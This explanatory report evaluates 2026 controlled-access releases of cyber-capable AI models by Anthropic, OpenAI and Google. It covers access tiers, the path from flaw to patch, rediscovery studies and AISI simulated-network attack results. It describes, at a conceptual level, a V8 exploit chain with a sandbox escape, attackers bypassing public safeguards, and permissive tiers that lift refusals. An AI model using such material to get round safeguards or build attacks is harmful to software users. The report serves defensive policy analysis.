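# Evaluating controlled-access release of cyber-capable frontier AI models

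## What is a controlled-access release, and which programmes can be evaluated?

In a controlled-access release, a developer gives an AI model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users it has vetted. The model or version released this way is called the *restricted model*. In 2026, three large AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, adopted this practice for models that can find and exploit flaws in software. Such models are as useful to people who attack software as to those who defend it, so the companies gave them to vetted defenders first.

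The two main cases are OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which followed in April. Google opened its Fairwind Program in September. All three companies expect attackers to have comparable models eventually, and hope that defenders will repair their software before then. The *head start* is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting a comparable one. The company that grants it only partly controls its length, because another developer's model may reach the same level, which is called *replication*. If that developer publishes an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, nobody can withdraw access afterwards. OpenAI predicted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

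### From flaw to patch

Almost all software contains mistakes. Some are *vulnerabilities*, flaws that a person can use to break the software's security, and these can go unnoticed for decades. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement launching the programme, describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it.

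Finding such a flaw has traditionally required a skilled researcher to read the code or run the program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. AI models can now do much of this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes the procedure with Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model in Glasswing. A user gives the model a short instruction and access to a program. The model then reads the code, tests the places where it might fail and returns a report with a working *exploit*, which is code or input that uses a vulnerability to do something unauthorised. Browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection, so one flaw often gives an attacker little, and serious exploits tend to chain two or more together.

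A flaw that a model reports is only a *candidate finding* until a person confirms it. In open-source software, a few maintainers do much of this work. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, on spending hours a day on security reports, many of them very good. Only months earlier, the Linux kernel's maintainers had been getting AI-generated reports that were obviously wrong.

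Someone who finds a flaw can use it, sell it, publish it, or tell the maintainers privately and publish details only later. The last option is called *coordinated disclosure*. Many outside researchers follow it and earn "bug bounties", which are payments from vendors for valid reports. According to Mosk, about 7,200 outside people and teams received credit for at least one vulnerability in 2024. Secrecy during the repair does not guarantee safety, because someone else may find the same flaw independently (*rediscovery*). *Zero-day exploitation* is the use of a flaw by attackers before it is publicly disclosed or repaired. Mosk cites research finding that such flaws stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after defenders detect the attack.

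The maintainers then publish a patch, and users have to install it. The period before they do is dangerous because the patch and its notice show attackers where to look, and attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. Records usually show when a vendor released a fix, but not when thousands of customers installed it.

Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from *CVE records* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Each is a public entry with a standard number for one disclosed vulnerability. It gives the publication date, the affected vendor, the type of weakness, a measure of severity and usually the finder's name. Separate catalogues list flaws that attackers have used. Flaws that a company finds and fixes in its own internal systems often never get a CVE record.

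Severity ratings mostly follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which scores flaws from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and scores of 9.0 or above are "critical". The score is higher if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no password or unwitting help from a user, and gains control of data or the machine. It measures how much harm a flaw could do, not how likely anyone is to attack it. Some vendors use their own scales, and descriptions of flaws vary with the writer. Willison looked up the OpenBSD flaw and found that the project's fix dated from 25 March 2026, two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. OpenBSD had filed it as a reliability fix, with a one-line note that certain malformed packets could crash the system.

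A case involving V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, illustrates most of the process from finding a flaw to protecting users. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff used a restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to examine V8. The V8 compiler skipped a check when it converted values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. Programs use whole numbers to pick a position in a list, and they normally test that the number is within the list's range. The compiler could wrongly treat the large number as within range and omit that test, which could let an attacker read or overwrite memory belonging to other parts of the program. The model also found a second flaw that allowed an escape from the "sandbox", the region of memory meant to contain such damage. OpenAI's researchers validated the findings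 and reported them privately to Google, which issued a fix and a CVE number, CVE-2026-15903. The fix protected users only once their browsers had updated.

### One skill, two uses

A criminal could have taken nearly every step in the V8 case except the report to Google. Defenders also need working exploits, which prove to busy maintainers that a flaw is real, help rank it against others, and provide a way to check that the patch works. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a developer about to patch a product or from someone who means to break into it. The two differ in permission and intent, and nobody can be certain of either from the wording of the request.

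Developers usually limit misuse by training the model to refuse harmful requests and by running *safeguard classifiers*, smaller AI systems that detect and block risky requests or answers. Both methods also block legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. To avoid this, a developer offering controlled access checks the person or organisation and loosens the limits for those who pass.

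### Project Glasswing as launched

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that Anthropic had not trained specifically for security work. The company attributed the model's skill in that area to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. It reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every leading operating system and browser, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

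The twelve launch partners were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants were to use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software: looking for flaws in code, testing compiled programs without the source code, securing individual devices, and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

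Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It said it would report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the fixes it could disclose. For unpatched flaws, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from the details of the flaws. The details can't be recovered from a hash, but once they are published, anyone can check that Anthropic had written them down in April.

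Anthropic guarded against misuse mainly through its choice of participants. At launch, it wrote that it still had to develop safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to test new ones on a less capable model first. When it enlarged the programme in June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a wide release.

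Anthropic's selection of participants was far from random. Mosk points out that all the launch partners are headquartered in the United States and are among the largest makers of software that other firms depend on. Companies under Chinese or Russian control could not take part, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers who earn their living from bug bounties did not get the model either. The starting date is also less clear than the announcement suggests, since partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by 7 April.

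### Trusted Access for Cyber and its three levels

OpenAI had outlined a scheme of this kind in December 2025. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* describes it as a trusted-partner system that would give only known groups the latest models for security purposes. The version OpenAI launched on 5 February 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex, was more open. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and research teams could apply for an invitation-only level with more permissive models. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work.

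In April OpenAI widened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that the company did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective criteria such as identity checks. Individuals could apply through a web page and companies through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Members who went through further checks could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the company's main model that refuses fewer requests and can also analyse compiled software without its source code.

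By 7 May there were three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains them using the example of a known flaw in React Server Components, a technology for building websites.

- **GPT-5.5 (default).** Anyone could use this model, with standard safeguards. If a user asked for a working exploit for the React flaw, the system flagged the request or the model declined and offered something safer, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions.
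- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber.** Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals. It wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but would not run the exploit against a live website.
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber.** A smaller group, with stronger verification, got a more permissive version for penetration testing and similar work. It produced the live-target attack and tested it on the local server.

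OpenAI stated that it meant this first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. Under Glasswing, outsiders had no version of Mythos Preview, whereas the public had been using GPT-5.5 for about two weeks when the Cyber version appeared. The head start that OpenAI gave its vetted users in May therefore depended on the public model's safeguards, because an attacker who could get round them would have had much the same capability.

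The table compares the two designs as Anthropic described its own in April and OpenAI in May.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who is admitted | Twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software | Thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams; a smaller group for GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| How they are vetted | Anthropic selects the organisations; open-source maintainers can apply through a separate scheme | Identity checks for individuals, review of organisations, further verification for the most permissive model |
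| What is unlocked | A more capable model that the public cannot use | Fewer refusals on a model the public already has; a more permissive variant at the top level |
| How use is watched | No monitoring terms in the launch announcement | Automated monitors for suspicious activity, account-level controls, possible limits on use that OpenAI cannot see |
| What is published | A public report within 90 days; hashes of unpatched flaws | No dated report; a later technical account of GPT-5.5-Cyber's findings |

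### Google's programme, and the present form of each

Google runs a comparable programme. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced a pilot on 21 July that offered a small security model only to governments and trusted partners. Its successor, the Fairwind Program, opened on 2 September with more than 650 partners. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) lists the priority groups as governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology. Under the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google runs background checks on applicants. Partners must limit access to their internal security teams and track employees' use, and they may not share or resell access.

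At the end of September, Google also gave these defenders a version of its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026). Paying customers got the version with guardrails about two weeks later. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reports that Google was then opening Fairwind to hundreds more partners.

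Anthropic's programme has changed a good deal since April. In August the company widened defenders' access to a successor model, Mythos 5, and set up a $35 million credit fund, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October it announced that Glasswing members would move into a larger, three-tier scheme, whose rules appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. All three tiers include the newer Mythos models.

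Defense Access, the lowest tier, is open to individuals, who must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that do authorised offensive testing, with up to 75 users each. Applicants must supply evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users per organisation and covers testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier with the US government. By default, the company retains users' data in every tier to look for misuse, and some classifier blocks remain.

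OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak Access. Since August it has had two tiers above ordinary use, Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and exploit development. On OpenAI's internal set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or developing a chain of exploits, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Blue removed the external guardrails, but the model's trained refusals remained. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Unlike its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, it was also trained for greater skill at some tasks.

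Under the current rules on OpenAI's help pages, individuals can apply only for Blue and must have a physical security key. On the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users get the same safeguards as the public, and only Red users get reduced refusals. Access to the strongest security model requires a further approval. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks. The model's "Critical" rating is a step above its predecessor's "High" rating.

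### Which programmes lend themselves to evaluation

The first two months of Glasswing are the best case to study. The programme has an announced start, a published list of launch partners, and a set of large technology firms that could not join at any point. Mosk uses all three to compare the CVE records of firms with and without access. However, the partners were already unusual firms, and any comparison group may include participants that were not named. The difficulty grows from June, when Anthropic extended access to roughly 150 more organisations without disclosing their names.

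The effects of Trusted Access for Cyber are much harder to isolate. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organisations in April, but thousands of individual members are anonymous to outsiders. People joined at different times, and the models and rules changed every few months. Researchers can test what each access level permits and study particular flaws that members found, but they would need membership data from OpenAI to make a before-and-after comparison like the one possible for Glasswing. Fairwind has clear published conditions but only three months of history, so most of the flaws found under it have not yet been through disclosure and patching.

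### Timeline

- **December 2025:** OpenAI outlines a trusted-partner system for its security-capable models.
- **5 February 2026:** OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber.
- **March 2026:** Glasswing's launch partners are already using Claude Mythos Preview.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces Project Glasswing.
- **14 April 2026:** OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber and introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber.
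- **7 May 2026:** OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.
- **19 May 2026:** IBM announces that it has joined Project Glasswing.
- **2 June 2026:** Anthropic extends Glasswing to roughly 150 further organisations.
- **21 July 2026:** Google announces a limited-access pilot for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.
- **Early August 2026:** OpenAI delays its model Astra after safety tests find critical hacking abilities.
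- **10 August 2026:** OpenAI introduces Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT-5.6-Cyber.
- **August 2026:** Anthropic widens defenders' access to Mythos 5.
- **2 September 2026:** Google launches the Fairwind Program.
- **30 September 2026:** Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with first access for Fairwind partners.
- **6 October 2026:** Anthropic launches the three-tier Cyber Verification Program and begins moving Glasswing members into it.
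- **Mid-October 2026:** Google releases Gemini 4 Argon to developers and businesses.
- **5 November 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers.

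## What would count as success or failure?

A controlled-access programme succeeds if attackers do less damage than they would have done under some other release decision, by enough to outweigh the programme's drawbacks. Nobody can observe that difference directly, because a developer makes only one release decision. Evaluators therefore check the steps by which the programme should work, and estimate what would have happened under a different decision (the *counterfactual*).

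### The causal chain

The programmes of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all depend on the same sequence of events:

1. Vetted defenders get the capability before attackers do.
2. The defenders find flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used.
3. Maintainers confirm the flaws and publish patches that work.
4. Users install the patches before attackers catch up.

A failure at any one step can cancel the benefit, even if the other three go well.

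Defenders may not get a head start. An attacker can steal the model or take over a participant's account, and a rival developer can publish an equally capable model within weeks. Some attackers may already have comparable models when the release begins. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee et al., 2025) points out that adversaries can adapt open models, steal advanced ones or build their own, as Chinese intelligence services might.

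The second step can appear to succeed because participants fix hundreds of flaws, yet still fail. Large programs may contain so many flaws that defenders and attackers seldom find the same ones, and participants could then fix none that attackers would have used.

At the third step, the usual limit is the maintainers' time. They have to reproduce each reported flaw, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything else. If reports arrive faster than they can do this, the list of known but unrepaired flaws grows, and attackers would have reason to steal it.

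The last step can fail because users take from a few days to several months to install a patch. Attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, so a programme that produces many patches for rarely updated software could increase attacks for a while.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a group of widely used programs contains 1,000 serious flaws, and that defenders have a head start of three months. Participants find 60% of the flaws (600) and report half of those to maintainers (300). Maintainers patch 40% of the reported flaws (120), and users install 70% of the patches in time (84):

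1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 84

If attackers would have found 30% of these 84 flaws, about 25 of the repairs mattered, but the developer could truthfully announce 600 discoveries, 24 times the number of repairs that mattered.

The next table shows how many of the removed flaws attackers would have found, for different head starts and patch rates. It keeps the 300 reported flaws and the 30% overlap with attackers, and assumes that a longer head start gives more users time to install each patch.

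| Head start | 20% of reported flaws patched | 40% patched | 80% patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month (30% of patches installed) | 5 | 11 | 22 |
| Three months (70% installed) | 13 | 25 | 50 |
| Six months (90% installed) | 16 | 32 | 65 |

From the middle cell, doubling the patch rate adds 25 flaws, while doubling the head start adds only 7, because the extra months in the table help only with installation. If maintainers instead worked steadily at 40 patches a month, they would produce twice as many patches in six months as in three, and a longer head start would help much more. An extra month of restriction helps little if maintainers have stopped making progress.

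In the example, attackers who catch up would find 30% of the 916 remaining flaws, or about 275. That is about 8% fewer than they would have found without the programme. The reduction would make little difference to an attacker who needs only one way into a network, though it might hinder one who needs several flaws that work together in a particular browser.

### Compared with what?

The 84 removed flaws mean little without a comparison. If the developer had released nothing, defenders would still have had older models and ordinary methods. If they would have removed 50 flaws that way in the same three months (the numbers here are again invented), the programme added 34, of which about 10 mattered. If a larger vetted group would have removed 110, the programme removed 26 fewer than wider vetted access would have.

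Flaw counts are a poor way to compare controlled access with open release, in which anyone may use the model without special restrictions. Open release would give the model to many more defenders, who might well repair more flaws. But attackers would get it on the same day and could exploit each flaw in the months before the repair reached users. A controlled-access programme could therefore produce fewer patches than an open release and still be the better choice, if it prevented enough damage from those attacks.

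A general release with safeguards is harder to judge, because the outcome depends on how well the safeguards work. If they stop nearly all serious misuse and allow most defensive work, restricting the model to vetted users denies everyone else months of protection for little gain. If attackers bypass them within days, the result is close to an open release. Anthropic was in effect assessing this alternative in June when it said that no developer had safeguards strong enough for a wide release. For OpenAI's first GPT-5.5-Cyber, the comparison is narrower. The public already had GPT-5.5, so in May the programme mostly helped verified defenders do more work with fewer refusals.

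"No release" also means only that one developer withholds its model. If a rival would have published a comparable model anyway, an evaluator who assumes that attackers would have had no such model will misjudge the programme. The date of the assessment matters too, because after two years attackers may have the capability whichever option the developer chose. The lasting benefit would then be that defenders had fixed some flaws by that time.

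### Differential access

Ee and colleagues wrote before either Project Glasswing or Trusted Access for Cyber existed, and their report supplies much of the theory behind such programmes. They define *differential access* as shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. They objected that developers usually based access decisions on possible misuse, without asking whether important defenders could adopt the model safely. They describe three approaches, which become stricter as a model's capabilities grow.

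*Promote Access* suits lower-risk models. The developer makes the model widely available, perhaps by publishing its parameters, and may offer early access or money to defenders who would otherwise be slow to use it. Malicious users can get it too, and the developer has little oversight.

*Manage Access* is for medium-risk models and some higher-risk ones. The developer checks users' identities and gives different groups different permissions. A major operating-system maker might get the model with minimal safeguards, while a small security firm could develop test exploits but not plan an attack on a named target. This approach takes more administration and can delay legitimate defenders.

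*Deny by Default* limits the most dangerous capabilities to a few selected defenders. One of the authors' examples is a system that finds and exploits flaws so quickly that it makes the present disclosure process obsolete. Even then, they think developers should look for ways to help defenders. A developer could keep the model to itself and offer its results as a service, by testing other organisations' systems or telling them about flaws. Glasswing can also be judged against this alternative, which would produce findings without giving outsiders the model.

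To choose between the approaches, a developer first rates the model on a scale such as the UK AI Security Institute's, which runs from no cyber skill (0) to the skill of a well-resourced state (6). The model's overall rating is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. The developer then considers how securely each group of defenders could use the model and how much other people depend on that group.

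Glasswing resembles one of the report's sample schemes, a "rapid response force" of organisations on which much other software depends. Trusted Access for Cyber is closer to another, which lets many vetted researchers request exploits that the system refuses to give ordinary users. The report classes both sample schemes as Manage Access. At launch, Glasswing also had features of Deny by Default, since the public had no access to any version of Mythos Preview.

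Ee and colleagues advise developers to set a specific goal before they choose participants. Evaluators also need a specific goal, because almost any activity would satisfy an aim such as "strengthening defenders", whereas a programme that aims to reduce flaws in widely used open-source libraries can fail. Ee and colleagues offer their framework as a starting point, and say that developers would need much more detailed threat models to justify a given level of restriction.

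### Does finding flaws reduce attackers' supply?

The second step of the chain has been in dispute since long before AI models could find flaws. In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether the whole effort of finding and publishing them was worthwhile. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considers someone who has just discovered a flaw and must decide whether to disclose it. Disclosure brings a patch, but it also tells every attacker about the flaw, and many users will be slow to update. Call the cost of the resulting attacks C_public. If the finder keeps quiet, nothing happens unless someone else finds the flaw. In the worst case that person is an attacker, who uses it secretly for a time (C_private) until defenders notice and the public attacks follow anyway. With a probability *p* of rediscovery, disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only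 if:

*p* × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

If *p* is 50%, disclosure is worthwhile only if the secret attacks do at least as much damage as the public ones, and it is almost never worthwhile if *p* is close to zero.

Rescorla then examined 1,391 flaws from a public database for evidence that researchers were depleting the supply, because a large, undiminished pool would make rediscovery of any one flaw unlikely. In four operating systems, among them Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the rate of discovery showed no significant overall decline. When flaws from 1997 to 2000 were grouped by the year they were introduced, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. On the most favourable reading, half of the flaws would disappear in roughly two and a half to three and a half years, but the data were also consistent with no shrinkage.

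These results are weaker than they may look. The database had many errors, and Rescorla could not measure how hard people were searching for flaws, so more searching may have hidden a decline. The argument also depends partly on slow patching. Rescorla accepted that faster automatic updates would make disclosure more attractive, and that companies might gain by fixing flaws without announcing them. Glasswing's participants can fix flaws unannounced in software they have not yet released.

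On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon immediately objected to the assumption about rediscovery, saying that experience showed a strong correlation between the bugs one person finds and the bugs others are likely to find. Rescorla agreed that the extent of independent rediscovery was an open question.

Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often outsiders find a flaw that someone else is keeping private. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, for flaws that had no public patch when researchers found them. Outsiders had discovered and disclosed 0.87% of a typical stock of these flaws after 90 days and 5.7% after a year. Over the full 14 years, the figure was 40%. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws became public or were fixed.

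Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, looked instead at flaws that people had reported to vendors. In 2,679 records of mostly high- or critical-severity flaws, they counted how often a second, independent party reported the same flaw. The overall rate was 12.7%. It was 21.9% for Android, 14.0% for the Firefox browser, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In Android and Chrome, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

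The two results are compatible because they describe different groups of people. Ablon and Bogart compared the holdings of one group of exploit developers with what became public. They suggest that such developers look for different flaws, and use different methods, than researchers who intend to publish. Herr and colleagues compared people who report flaws with one another. Their count stops when the patch appears, because people then have little reason to report the flaw again. The records are also incomplete. For example, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one. Neither study could measure what other attackers were keeping to themselves, which is what an evaluator most needs to know.

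### How AI changes the estimates

Rescorla assumed that different researchers examine different parts of a program, so their discoveries are mostly independent. That assumption is much less safe if researchers all give similar instructions to a few AI models. The Linux kernel's maintainers saw more duplicate reports early in 2026. Willy Tarreau (wtarreau, 2026, *Significant raise of reports*) described daily duplicates on the kernel's security list as "something that never happened before". Another maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*), wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*, Linus Torvalds, who created the kernel, also complained of "enormous duplication" by people using the same tools.

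These accounts come from people who handle the reports, but they don't include a rate. Duplicates become more common simply because there are more reports, and the reports come only from people willing to tell the maintainers. Controlled tests give a better idea of how often one model can find what another has found.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 publicly disclosed flaws that an AI scanner had discovered in eight open-source projects. The models received the vulnerable code and were told which files to examine, but they were not given descriptions of the flaws. The best model found 65 of the 95 (68%) in four attempts, and the ten models together found 85. The models did worse on code in C, the language of the Linux kernel, where the best model found 28 of 45 flaws and the median model found 14.

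The researchers work for AISLE, the company whose scanner made the original discoveries. Their test was also much easier than a real search, in which an attacker would have to work out which files to examine. The models produced about four distinct findings for every known flaw they recovered, and someone would have to sort through them.

Models found a much smaller share of the flaws in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), which covers six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, again with the relevant file supplied. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight model Kimi K2 found none. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the difference between the tests suggests that rediscovery depends heavily on which flaws are included.

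The table applies several of these rates to the 84 flaws removed in the hypothetical example. The last column uses Rescorla's formula to give the minimum damage that secret attacks must do, relative to public ones, for disclosure to do more good than harm. Because the rates cover different populations and periods, the rows show how sensitive the answer is to the choice of rate and should not be read as forecasts.

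| Assumed rate of rediscovery | Removed flaws that attackers would have found | Secret damage needed, as a multiple of public damage |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart, one year) | 5 | 16.5 |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues) | 11 | 6.9 |
| 30% (invented) | 25 | 2.3 |
| 68% (Simecek and colleagues, best model) | 57 | 0.5 |

If AI has raised the rate of rediscovery, finding and fixing flaws is worth more than it was in 2004, but restricting a model is not necessarily worth more. Flaws that cheap models can find need urgent repair because attackers can already find them, but defenders can find them without a restricted model. The restricted model contributes most on flaws that only it can find. Fixing these helps later, when attackers' models improve, so a programme has the most to gain from flaws just beyond the reach of attackers' present tools.

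More frequent rediscovery also makes secrecy riskier. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to an open-source security mailing list, Bachmeyer (2026) argues that maintainers should refuse an embargo on AI-found flaws if it would slow the repair, because they can't know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet. The argument is strong for flaws that public models can find, but weaker for those that only a restricted model can find, as long as only vetted users have access to it.

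AI may also make public attacks worse. In Ablon and Bogart's records, developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit. A model that writes one in hours shortens the time users have to install a patch. In Rescorla's formula, this raises C_public and makes disclosure less attractive unless patching also speeds up.

It is still unclear whether AI can find so many software flaws that few remain. A model can reread an entire program each time the code changes, which few human teams could do, and it may eventually find nearly every flaw it is capable of finding. But programmers keep adding code, and a stronger model may reveal flaws that the earlier one missed. A useful test would run successive models on the same version of a program, with the same budget, and check whether each finds fewer new serious flaws than the last.

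### Costs

A programme can make attackers wait longer and still be a bad choice. The most obvious drawback is that some defenders don't get access. Ee and colleagues mention water utilities, schools and healthcare facilities, which are attractive targets but often can't afford even basic security services. These organisations benefit when software suppliers with access fix shared products, but they gain much less if their weak points are in their own settings or in custom software that no participant examines. Independent researchers and small security firms are also excluded, and some would have found flaws that large companies missed.

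Delay is a separate harm that also affects people who are eventually admitted. Ee and colleagues warn of an "offensive overhang", in which a few governments or leading companies have powerful models and most defenders have nothing similar. If one of those models is stolen or used aggressively, the restriction will have left the victims less prepared. An evaluator should therefore ask which attackers the programme delays. Delaying petty criminals by six months may be worthwhile even if the policy has no effect on a hostile state, but a single figure for the head start would overstate the benefits.

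Controlled access also concentrates power. The developer decides who counts as a legitimate defender, and large participants can gain an advantage over smaller competitors. Ee and colleagues raise possible antitrust problems, and note that security researchers have long valued openness because it lets more people check one another's work. They recommend that developers explain how they grant access. Publishing the criteria would let outsiders see who is excluded and why, but the people excluded would still not have access to the model.

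These drawbacks are hard to express as a number of flaws, but an evaluator can at least count the qualified applicants who were refused, measure how long others waited, and compare both with the date when attackers got a similar model.

### Criteria for each indicator

The table sets out what different results would mean. A result "for" or "against" changes the balance of evidence but does not settle the verdict alone.

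| Indicator | Would count for the programme | Would count against it | Would settle nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Outside reviewers confirm serious flaws that public models miss when given the same time and budget | Public models find most of the same flaws | A large number of candidate findings |
| Patches | Users install fixes for most of the serious flaws before comparable models reach attackers | Most reported flaws are still unpatched when attackers catch up | A count of patches, with no total for reported flaws and no installation data |
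| Rediscovery | Later models, run on the old code, find many flaws that participants have already fixed | Attackers use flaws that participants had found but kept secret during a long repair | Duplicate reports from defenders who use the same tool |
| Length of the head start | Comparable models reach attackers months after typical users have installed the patches | An open-weight model of similar ability appears before maintainers have fixed much | A rival's similar score on one benchmark |
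| Effect of access | Participants fix more than similar firms without access, beyond any earlier difference | A study large enough to detect a useful effect finds none | A rise in participants' CVE records alone |
| Attacks | Attacks on participants' software fall relative to attacks on similar software | Investigators trace serious attacks to the restricted model | A rise or fall in attacks overall |
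| Control of access | Independent testers try to misuse the model and the controls stop them | Unauthorised people use the model for weeks before anyone notices | No publicly reported leak |
| Reach | Small and poorly funded defenders soon get access or patched products | Qualified defenders wait while attackers already have similar models | The number of members |
| Later release | The developer widens access after meeting conditions that it published in advance | The developer releases the model to match a rival, with serious flaws still unpatched | A wider release with no stated reason |

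## How far ahead was the restricted model, and how soon did others catch up?

Claude Mythos Preview's lead in April 2026 varied by task. The model was well ahead of its rivals at building exploits, but less clearly ahead at finding flaws to exploit. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to it in simulated attacks on company networks.

An attacker who starts from a published patch only needs to build an exploit, while defenders gain most from finding flaws. A model's lead in building exploits is therefore better evidence of the danger of releasing it than of its benefit to vetted users.

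### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Mythos Preview before its launch. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a few skills in isolation, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

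AISI therefore also builds "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with a route of attack planted in them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not complete another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

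These ranges are easier than most real targets because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The institute later received a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 first succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 3 of 10.

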